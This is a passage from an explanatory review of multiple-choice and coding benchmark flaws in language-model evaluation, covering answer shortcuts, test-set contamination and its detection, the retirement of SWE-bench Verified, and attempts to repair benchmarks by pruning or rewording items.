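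There is good evidence that TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version had such shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, explains that they had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help with marking free answers. The original multiple-choice scoring computed the probability of each answer separately, but other evaluators began to show models all the options at once, which made the one option that was not a paraphrase stand out. The 6% in the table is therefore probably too low.

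On AQuA, the rule may instead report too many items. The questions have five options, so blind guessing would score 20%, and the three models did little better. Algebra options are mostly numbers, which reveal little about the question, so the rule reports nearly every correct guess as a shortcut, including the lucky ones. The results also depend on which model guesses. On HellaSwag, the rule would report 31% of items with GPT-5 alone and 12% with Gemini alone.

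A model may also be remembering the question rather than inferring it. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that they cannot rule this out, although none of the inferred questions exactly matched the original wording. A model could still have remembered the gist of an item, and ARC and MMLU are old and widely copied. The rule would then treat an item as free of shortcuts because the model had memorised it. The toolkit searches the web for leaked items separately, which should catch some of these cases. A more direct test would use items written after the models were trained. If the models could still infer most of the questions, this would show that they can do so without having memorised them.

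### What the dispute is about

Chandak and colleagues argue that any above-chance accuracy from the options alone casts doubt on a benchmark, because the model "does not even know what question it is answering". Cao and colleagues also treat answer bias as a fault in the evaluation, but attribute it to contamination. Balepur and colleagues object to only some kinds of answering from the options. They compare models to students who use partial knowledge to make informed guesses, and argue that a model that eliminates false options is using the skills the test is meant to measure. Balepur and Rudinger worked on the 2024 paper, the 2025 study and the toolkit, so much of the evidence for the more lenient view comes from one group.

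The two sides also want to draw different conclusions from a score. If someone wants to know whether a model has a piece of knowledge, success by elimination is evidence that it does. This matters for a test of hazardous biology, where a model that can rule out three false statements about a pathogen clearly has some knowledge of it. Chandak and colleagues want to know whether a model can produce an answer without being given options, as most users need it to, and for that purpose even skilful elimination makes the score too high.

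Question inference is useless in a normal test, where the model is given the question. In the traces with the question included, the models never tried to guess it. A high option-only score that comes from question inference therefore does not mean that the normal score is inflated. A preference for long options or for the odd one out could still inflate the normal score, since a model can use such cues whenever it does not know the answer.

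This changes the earlier estimate of inflation, (1 − *k*) × (*b* − 1/4), where *k* is the share of answers a model knows and *b* is its success rate on the rest. That estimate used option-only accuracy for *b*, which includes successes from question inference. In the earlier example, a model that knew 80% of the answers and had an option-only accuracy of 55% gained 6 points. If its option-only accuracy would be 40% without question inference, the gain is only 3 points.

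## How much does contamination raise scores, and can it be detected without the training data?

How much contamination raises a total score depends on the share of items that leaked and the extra accuracy a model gains on them. Both numbers are hard to find, because most developers keep their training data private and because a leaked item adds nothing to the score if the model has forgotten it or would have answered it correctly anyway.

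### How test items get into training data

Test items enter training data most directly through the benchmark's own file. Researchers post the items online, often with the answers, and developers' web crawlers collect them. Removing that file from the training data may not be enough. People quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly.

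Exam questions may have been online before anyone put them in a benchmark. Annotators for the *BenchMarker* toolkit searched for items by hand and found many on flashcard and tutoring sites. The toolkit's automatic search found 45% of the MMLU items it checked, which come from student exams, but almost none of the HellaSwag items, which a language model wrote.

Benchmark items can also enter the training data during fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that fine-tuning sets may contain questions and answers much like those in benchmarks, and that some developers may include test items to get a higher score.

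Leaked test material is hardest to remove when its wording has changed. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models. A filter that looks for exact copies can miss all of these, as well as translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained many items with the same meaning as test items, even though its developers had made strong efforts to filter out duplicates.

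### Comparing items found online with the rest

A simple way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on items that are online with its accuracy on items that are not. *BenchMarker* makes this comparison for 12 benchmarks, averaging the results of 10 models. The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on items found online | Accuracy on the rest |
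|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 78% |
| ARC | 90% | 87% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 90% | 91% |
| SuperGPQA | 47% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 78% |
| SAT mathematics | 74% | 79% |

Accuracy was higher on the items found online in only 4 of the 12 benchmarks. One of those was HellaSwag, where the search found hardly any items. Another was a test of social reasoning on which the models scored 100% on the items found online, probably because there were very few of them. The average over all 12 benchmarks was 78% for items found online and 76% for the rest, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainties of 4 and 3 points. The developers conclude that contamination tends to inflate accuracy, but outside MMLU their figures give little support for this.

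Even the MMLU gap may have a cause other than memorisation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer sites copy them. Suppose models have memorised nothing and correctly answer 90% of questions on common topics and 70% of those on rare topics. If common topics make up three quarters of the items found online and one quarter of the rest, models will score 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest, the same 10-point gap as on MMLU.

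The search also misclassifies items, which would make any real effect look smaller. Among 229 hand-checked items, 86% of those it flagged as online were correct, but its published scores imply that it found only about 56% of the items that people could find online. The same scores imply that more than a third of the items it didn't flag were online.

Removing the items found online did not change the ranking of the 10 models, possibly because all the models had seen much the same web pages. Removing such items could still change the ranking if one developer had trained on a test far more than the others. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0% without the items found online, but removing the same number of random items lowered it almost as much, to 87.1%.

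Reddy M and Karmakar offer a different estimate for MMLU. They flagged 18.1% of science and engineering questions as contaminated and say that removing these would lower accuracy by about 5.4 points. They calculated this figure by multiplying the reported accuracy of 74% by the flagged share and by a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing scores. For the figure to be right, models would have to answer about 98% of the flagged questions and 69% of the others correctly, which the paper does not show.

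### Exposing models on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of difficulty by choosing which items to include in a model's training data. Bordt and colleagues did this and measured a 17-point gain that mostly faded with further training.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used an even more controlled design with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task shows an identifier and four possible values, and a private list matches each identifier to its correct value. Nobody can work out the correct value from the task, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks in that language and the other on the remaining half, with each training record repeated 32 times. Every task therefore had a score from an adapter that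 had seen its answer and a score from one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a starting level of about 25%, depending on the model and programming language. Gemma 4 31B gained more than Mistral 7B on database queries but less on Python. Singh does not propose using these figures to correct scores on other benchmarks, and they would be poorly suited to that because the gain also depends on settings such as how strongly the adapter acts on the model.

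The gains were almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, averaging 6.3 points both before and after. The reworded tasks still depended on the same pairing of identifier and value, which shows why rewording a test is an unreliable way to measure contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. They take the fall as a sign that models rely on familiar wording, but it could equally come from rewrites that lost a detail. GPT-4o itself scored 9 points higher on the reworded questions.

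The number of copies of a test set in the training data also affects scores, particularly when a model has to write out its answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of models trained from scratch on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. A model may have to write hundreds of words without straying from a memorised MATH solution, whereas for a memorised multiple-choice item it only has to recognise the right option.

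Leaks can also raise scores on items that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training on items with the same meaning as test items raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark did not change. Training on a realistic number of such items also improved accuracy on other items from the same benchmark. Comparing scores on leaked and clean items would miss that part of the effect, because both scores rise.

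### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also occurs outside multiple-choice tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

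Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they launched models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct solution that used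 any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the report did not specify. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, 3 points above the best score at the time. The maximum could be lower, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

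However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 points to its score. One of these tasks required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project being fixed, had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. Because faulty tests lower the scores of models without information about the hidden requirements, they increase the advantage a model gets from any memory of the original fix.

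To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini wrote out the problem and the exact fix when given only a task's identifier, and GPT-5.2 produced another fix from a fragment of the problem report.

The evidence about Opus is weaker. It quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted. Those lines were in the project before the fix, so every model receives them as part of the test. Opus had evidently been trained on the project's code, but this example does not show that its training data included the solution. OpenAI also does not report how many tasks each model could recall, so its examples show that leaks happened but not how much they raised scores.

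OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks, none of them a complete fix. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which is otherwise very critical of benchmarks, warns against attributing this gap to contamination, since Pro's tasks are longer and harder by design. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the retirement of Verified to argue that nobody should publish a leaderboard without the results of such audits.

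### Searching for copies

When developers publish their training data, an evaluator can search it for the test items. The usual method breaks each item into overlapping runs of words, such as every run of 13, and counts how many appear in the data. Matches are the most direct evidence of contamination available, but this method misses paraphrases and translations.

For other models, the evaluator can search the web instead, assuming that whatever is online is probably in the training data. The result depends heavily on the search engine and on how matches are judged. Reddy M and Karmakar flagged an MMLU question only if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of its answer appeared in the top five results, which gave a contamination rate of 13.8%. *BenchMarker* reports 45% for the same benchmark, using a different search engine and a language model to judge whether the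 pages contained the question. Its results agreed with human checks only slightly better than chance when it used Reddy M and Karmakar's search engine (a kappa of 0.20, compared with 0.44 for Google).

A web search also cannot show whether a model was trained on a page or remembers it, so an evaluator has to test the model to find out.

### Looking for traces in the model

The best-known methods use the probabilities a model gives to a text to infer whether the model trained on it, which is called membership inference. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it trained on, so a test item with unusually low perplexity may have been in the training data. But a simple or repetitive sentence has low perplexity even if the model never trained on it. Some methods correct for this by looking only at the least likely words, comparing the text with slightly altered versions, or measuring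 its perplexity under another model.

Another kind of test uses the order of the items in the benchmark's file. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than a random one to receive the highest probability. The evaluator can compute the probability of the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. Singh notes that such tests give an exact guarantee on the rate of false alarms. But they cannot identify which items leaked, and they would probably miss a model trained on questions scattered across study sites.

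The evaluator can also hide one wrong option and ask the model to fill it in. The results on MMLU and the judges' exam showed that this can reveal memorisation, but that models sometimes match the hidden option by informed guessing.

Song and colleagues propose a more indirect test. Several copies of a model each delete part of a question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and another copy answers from the combined result. Song and colleagues argue that if the model scores higher this way than when it answers from a faithful copy of the question, the fragments must have triggered a memory of the test. They found such gains in several models. But they used only 100 questions, so a few lucky answers could noticeably change the score, and reading several versions of a question might help even a model that had never seen it.

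### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually judge membership tests by their AUC. This is the probability that a test scores a text the model trained on higher than one it did not, when both are picked at random. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

Many earlier evaluations made it too easy to detect which texts a model had been trained on. Some, for example, compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, so a detection method could succeed just by telling old pages from new ones. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and matching the seen and unseen texts as closely as possible in quality, date and vocabulary. A program that looked only at the words in the texts, without using the model, scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the matching worked.

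Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests, and the best two each averaged an AUC of just 0.68. One of these, among the simplest of the 18, adjusts a text's likelihood for how well an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. It did best on texts from the middle stage of training (0.78) and worst on those from the first and longest stage (0.59). Shi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the type of text, because curated mathematics problems such as GSM8K were far easier to detect than anything else. When they deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

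The winner of a competition held in July 2026 did slightly better. Teams had to identify which files were in the training data of StarCoder2, an open coding model (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). The organisers also tested the entries on new files and on a second model, Mellum, that the teams had not been able to use. To stop teams from relying on keywords, the organisers trained a simple classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files it misclassified. This may have overcorrected, since the words in the remaining files suggest the wrong answer.

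The winning entry, SERSEM, had an AUC of 0.77 on StarCoder2 and 0.75 on Mellum, while the likelihood-based methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. There were only two submissions. SERSEM gives less weight to routine code and more to comments, long names and other text that a person chose freely, and it uses the model's internal activations. It needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not use it on a closed model.

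An AUC of 0.77 is still too low to establish that a model has seen a particular item. If the scores of seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen files would correctly flag only about 27% of the seen ones.

### Testing a whole benchmark at once

Weak evidence about single items can add up over a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three methods that work this way:

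- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model finds the suspect items more familiar than similar items it has certainly not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same, but has a language model write the unseen items.
- CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each test item. This usually makes new material easier to predict, but helps less if the model already knows the dataset.

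The three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 tests on 25 models, or 60%. In one set of 32 tests per method, where the model had trained on the data in half the tests, Dataset Inference was right 28 times. CoDeC was right 16 times because it classified every dataset as contaminated. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right 12 times because a few thousand examples were too few for it to generate convincing new items.

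Dataset Inference did well there because the researchers had unseen text from the same source. Evaluators rarely have such text for a real benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues found that if evaluators instead compare the benchmark's official training items with its test items, the method could mistake ordinary differences between the two for signs of training. They conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of what a model trained on.

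A negative result can be misleading too, because the test may have been too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items an evaluator needs. Let *α* be the share of items that leaked and *e* the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. Averaged over the whole benchmark, contamination moves the score by only *α* × *e*, while the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the leak with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about

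number of items = (2.486 / (*α* × *e*))²

An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.66, if we again assume bell curves of equal width. With this test, the evaluator would need roughly 350 items to detect a leak of 20% of the benchmark, and about 5,700 to detect a leak of 5%. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a leak of less than about 12% would probably go unnoticed.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was inaccurate in all nine cases where they could test it properly, because it fails when the sample size it gives is small. It also assumes a large set of unseen items that match the benchmark, which is the main difficulty with Dataset Inference too.

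### OPD and its false alarms

Cao and colleagues offer a detector that needs no such comparison set and no access to the training data. They reason that a model that can find the correct option without the question, whatever the order, has probably seen the item. Their method, OPD, works on one item at a time:

1. Delete the question and keep the four options.
2. Shuffle the options four times to make four versions of the item.
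3. Ask the model to choose the correct option in each version.
4. Flag the item as contaminated if the model is right at least *T* times.

To test it, Cao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items, mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items as the clean set, and counted how many of each OPD flagged. They report recall, which is the share of contaminated items that it flagged, and precision, which is the share of flagged items that were contaminated. They do not report how often it flagged clean items, but because the two sets were the same size, we can calculate this:

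share of clean items flagged = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

At *T* = 2, recall was 0.847 and precision was 0.764, so OPD flagged 26% of the clean items (0.847 × 0.236 / 0.764). The first two columns of figures in the table are published, and the other three are calculated.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Clean items flagged | Flagged by blind guessing | Precision if 5% of items are contaminated |
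|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| *T* = 3 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 16% | 5% | 20% |
| *T* = 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 5% | 0.4% | 38% |

A model that guesses blindly has a 26% chance of being right at least twice in four attempts, and at *T* = 2 OPD flags clean items at about that rate. Higher thresholds produce fewer false alarms, but still many more than guessing would. This suggests that LLaMA-2-7B consistently favours the correct option on some items, even in a benchmark that the experiment treats as clean.

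OPD's published precision depends on half of the items being contaminated. In a benchmark of 10,000 items with 500 contaminated, OPD at *T* = 2 would correctly flag about 420 items and wrongly flag about 2,490, so only about one in seven flags would be right. Cao and colleagues nevertheless use *T* = 2 to prune benchmarks because it gives the highest F1, which combines precision and recall. Its F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the best rival they tested. But flagging every item in this experiment would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the rival was a weak baseline.

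The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. All the contaminated items came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU, so OPD may only have been distinguishing the two benchmarks. T5-Large's results showed that a model can learn patterns in HellaSwag's options from other HellaSwag items. LLaMA-2-7B could have learned these patterns from its 5,000 items, in which case OPD would also flag many HellaSwag items that the model had never seen.

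False alarms should also become more common with stronger models, which are better at working out the answer from the options. Qwen2-72B gets 48.8% of MMLU right without the question. If it does about as well with the options shuffled, it averages 1.95 correct answers per item in four attempts. At *T* = 2, the model gets at most one attempt right on an item that OPD does not flag, and at most four on an item that it does. OPD must therefore flag at least 32% of MMLU for this model, even if none of it leaked.

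A fairer test would train a model on a random half of HellaSwag's items and then run OPD on both halves. The share of untrained items that OPD flagged would be its false alarm rate. Cao and colleagues could do this with the model and data they already have.

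## Can a flawed benchmark be repaired by removing or rewriting items?

Writing new questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the 448 graduate-level science questions in GPQA at more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Many researchers have therefore tried to repair existing benchmarks by removing or rewriting faulty items.

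### Removing every item that any model can guess

Cao and colleagues also use OPD, their contamination detector, to prune benchmarks. They delete an item if OPD flags it for any of the 17 models they want to compare, with a threshold of two correct answers in four. They then score the same 17 models on the remaining items, this time with the questions included.

Average scores fell on every benchmark. The paper reports an average fall of 22.77 points on HellaSwag, but that is the figure for one model, Yi-1.5-34B. The 17 falls listed in the paper average 23.7 points. Cao and colleagues left C-Eval out of the results because so little of it remained.

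The rule deletes many items that have nothing wrong with them. Blind guessing triggers OPD 26% of the time at this threshold, so a perfectly clean item has a 74% chance of surviving one guessing model. If 17 models guess independently, its chance of surviving them all is

0.738¹⁷ ≈ 0.006

or about 60 items in every 10,000. Real models tend to favour the same options, so they flag many of the same items and more survive. Cao and colleagues do not report how many, but their scores give it away. All 17 scores on the pruned HellaSwag correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 976, and all 17 on the pruned ARC to whole numbers out of 460. Pruning therefore seems to have left about 10% of HellaSwag's usual 10,042 items and 39% of ARC's 1,165.

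The lower scores do not show how far the original ones were inflated, because the items were selected using the same models that were tested. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the items on a four-option test and otherwise picks a default option, which is unrelated to the correct answer. It scores 60% + 40% × 25%, or 70%. OPD flags every item on which the model's default option is correct. On the remaining items the default is always wrong, so the model scores 60%. Its score has fallen by 10 points, although the options contained no cues and the model had never seen the test.

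Pruning also removes items that models can guess because they know the subject, which makes the remaining test harder, and it misses contamination that shows up only when the prompt includes the question. InternLM-2.5-7B did best of the 17 models on HellaSwag without the start of the passage, and it also has the highest score on the pruned version, 62.5%. It may be good at the task, but having memorised which ending follows which passage could also explain its high score on the pruned version.

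### How many models must guess an item before it goes?

When evaluators remove items that models can answer without the context, the number removed depends heavily on how many models must answer correctly. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested ten models on HellaSwag without the start of each passage. At least one model chose the correct ending on 75% of the items, at least five did on 50%, and all ten did on 18%. Removing every item that any model answered correctly would therefore delete about four times as many items as removing only those that all ten answered correctly.

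*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses a strict criterion, treating an item as contaminated only if seven leading open models all answer it correctly from the options alone, each with a probability above 0.8. This flags 4.4% of MMLU, 3.5% of ARC and none of CommonsenseQA. By contrast, OPD must flag at least 32% of MMLU for Qwen2-72B alone, a model in both pools.

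*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) covers 43 image benchmarks and removes an item if models that cannot see the image score at least two thirds of the marks on average. It also removes items that every model gets right. Together, the two filters remove 30% of 386,324 items.

A strict deletion rule keeps more of the clean items but also more of the leaky ones. Evaluators can reduce this trade-off by making each model's result more reliable before combining them. Ovcharov, for example, gave one model eight attempts at each item and rejected the item if at least five answers were correct, which happens only 2.7% of the time with blind guessing. If 17 models guessed independently and any one of them could delete an item, about 62% of clean items would survive this test, compared with 0.6% under OPD.

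### A filter built with one model fails against a stronger one

Ovcharov's filter, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the selecting model, kept 8,128 items of the Ukrainian judges' exam, about two thirds of the total. Haiku scored 20.4% on these items without seeing the question, so Haiku's results showed no remaining answer bias. The score was below chance because the filter had removed the items Haiku could guess.

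But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not been used in the selection, still scored 51.5% and 49.3% on the same items without the questions. If Ovcharov had tested only Haiku, the filter would have looked like a success. He therefore keeps the selecting model separate from the models whose results he reports. Some benchmark papers give too little information to check for this separation. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, used models to screen out items that were too easy but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether those models also appear in its results.

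The filter did find items that models could answer without seeing the question. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of the 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without the question. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on this sample, so it would have scored about 60% without the questions on the whole exam before filtering. Filtering reduced this by only about 9 points.

The filter seems to have worked better against models that resemble Haiku. Ten of the 12 models chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from independent choices. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku only 35% of the time, and among the 11 models that use the options' content, its option-only score differed least between rejected and kept items. Across those 11 models, the correlation between agreement with Haiku and the size of this difference was 0.58, which is suggestive but weak evidence from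 so few models.

The same experiment provides a rough check on how much helping to select the items lowers a model's own score. With the questions included, Haiku scored 80.5% on the rejected sample and 57.5% on the kept one, a gap of 23 points. The 12 models that did not select items had an average gap of 18 points, and Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 25. With samples of 200 and 400 items, the difference between Haiku and the rest could be noise. Most of the gap therefore seems to exist because guessable items are easier for models in general. Selection could still lower scores more when all 17 models in a pool take part in it.

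Ovcharov tested one exam and one selecting model, and recommends filtering with several models from different companies. But the same failure had occurred earlier. *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that people scored 88% on its predecessor, SWAG, while the best models of 2018 scored below 60%. The language model BERT soon passed 86%. In response, the HellaSwag team had a newer model write wrong endings and kept those that fooled the models of the day, which then scored below 50%. InternLM-2.5-7B has since scored above 50% without seeing the start of the passage.

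### Replacing the wrong options

If wrong options are easy to spot because they are implausible, replacing them might solve the problem without shrinking the test. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options on 197 items with correct answers to other questions in the same legal specialisation, matched for type and length, so that every option was a genuine statement of law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

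Ovcharov suggests that one reason the new options overcorrected is that he chose ones that resembled the question. These also resembled each other, which made the correct answer the odd one out. Choosing options that resembled the correct answer reversed the problem, and he found no rule that brought the score to 25%.

He is too pessimistic about four-option tests when he calls the result "as exploitable" as the original, on the grounds that a test-taker could reverse the model's preference. Someone who ruled out Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 27.7% of the time (83.2% / 3), only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. A classifier trained to spot the odd one out might do better. Ordinary scores are more likely to suffer, because a model that guesses from the options when it does not know the answer will now do worse than chance.

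Ovcharov also had Sonnet write new wrong options, and a second model checked that they were definitely wrong. Given only the options, without the question, Sonnet then scored 38.1%, compared with 27.4% on the original versions of the same 113 items. It may have been recognising its own style, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Evaluators can easily avoid the risk by not using a model to write options for a test that will be used to evaluate models from its own family.

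### New faults in revised benchmarks

*BenchMarker* compares three revised benchmarks with their originals. MMLU-Redux corrects wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions in MMLU, MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by a language model, and GoldenSwag filters HellaSwag for better grammar and more suitable wrong endings. Its toolkit uses language models to check each item against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions, such as having one correct answer and plausible wrong ones. The last column shows the average for ten models given the questions.

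| Benchmark | Found online | Shortcuts | Writing rules broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 13% | 12% | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% |

The small differences in this table mean little. The best single judge of writing errors agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.53, and the shortcut rates seem to come from GPT-5 alone, which reports more shortcuts than the usual vote of three models. The results for particular rules are clearer. In GoldenSwag, the share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, as intended, but grammatical mismatches between the question and the options rose from 68% to 79%.

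The wrong options in MMLU-Pro are a more serious problem. The judges found implausible wrong options in 17% of its items, compared with 7% in MMLU, and supposedly wrong options that were actually correct in 22%, compared with 10%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. A model that understands the physics still has to guess which of the two is marked correct. Some of the 16-point drop in accuracy from MMLU to MMLU-Pro may therefore come from bad items rather than harder ones.

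HellaSwag has so many faulty items that removing them may not leave a useful test. When Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 items, it found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of them. One such ending suggests reupholstering a car seat in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". About a third of the items describe events in videos, and the rest come from how-to articles. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing the faulty items would eliminate most of the video descriptions, leaving a benchmark drawn almost entirely from how-to articles.

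Language models cannot yet repair flawed items reliably. *BenchMarker* gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B items from TruthfulQA with a list of the writing errors in each, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the items gained a new error.

### Removing the worst cues from TruthfulQA

A filter can also target particular cues instead of a model's guesses. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the 790 answer pairs in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. It described each answer by six surface features: the number of negative words, whether the answer opens with one, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. A simple classifier using only these features picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of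 0.715. Negative words provided most of the information.

Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern:

score = Σ |weight of feature| × |difference between the two answers on that feature|

The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. For example, if true answers usually contain more negative words, that feature adds nothing to the score of a pair whose false answer contains more of them. The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any removed pair that does not push the AUC above that limit.

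The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 476 pairs was 52.2%. Its AUC would stay at about 0.715 on a random selection of the same size, and was 0.603 after filtering with AFLite, an older method based on a neural network's representation of the text.

That comparison favours Audit-Prune, which chose its pairs by the same measure. Namjoo and colleagues therefore trained nine classifiers on either the full or the cleaned set and tested them on 131 new pairs whose false answers had the surface features typical of true ones. Training on the cleaned set clearly improved five of the nine. The accuracy of the classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B, for example, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing.

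Namjoo and colleagues accept that other cues may remain. A stronger check would be to retrain the options-only classifier that reached 83% on this version of TruthfulQA and measure its accuracy on the 476 pairs. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that negative words can be appropriate in true answers, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. Removing such pairs could make the test less representative of the errors it was meant to measure.

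### Rewording questions that models have memorised

Evaluators who suspect contamination often reword a benchmark, hoping that models will no longer recognise it. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this on ten open models and five benchmarks. They first used three detection methods to check that the models had not seen the benchmarks, although these methods can miss earlier exposure. They then trained each model on the original items, either mixed with 20,000 other examples or alone for three passes, and tested it on the updated items.

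They judged each method by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of items on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording.
- Resistance is the share of reworded items on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

Fidelity and resistance should both be close to 1. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity but poor resistance, while replacing a mathematics test with a history test would do the opposite. The table shows some of the MMLU results.

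| Change | Fidelity | Resistance, mixed training | Resistance, test items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Options reordered | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New recall questions based on the old items | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

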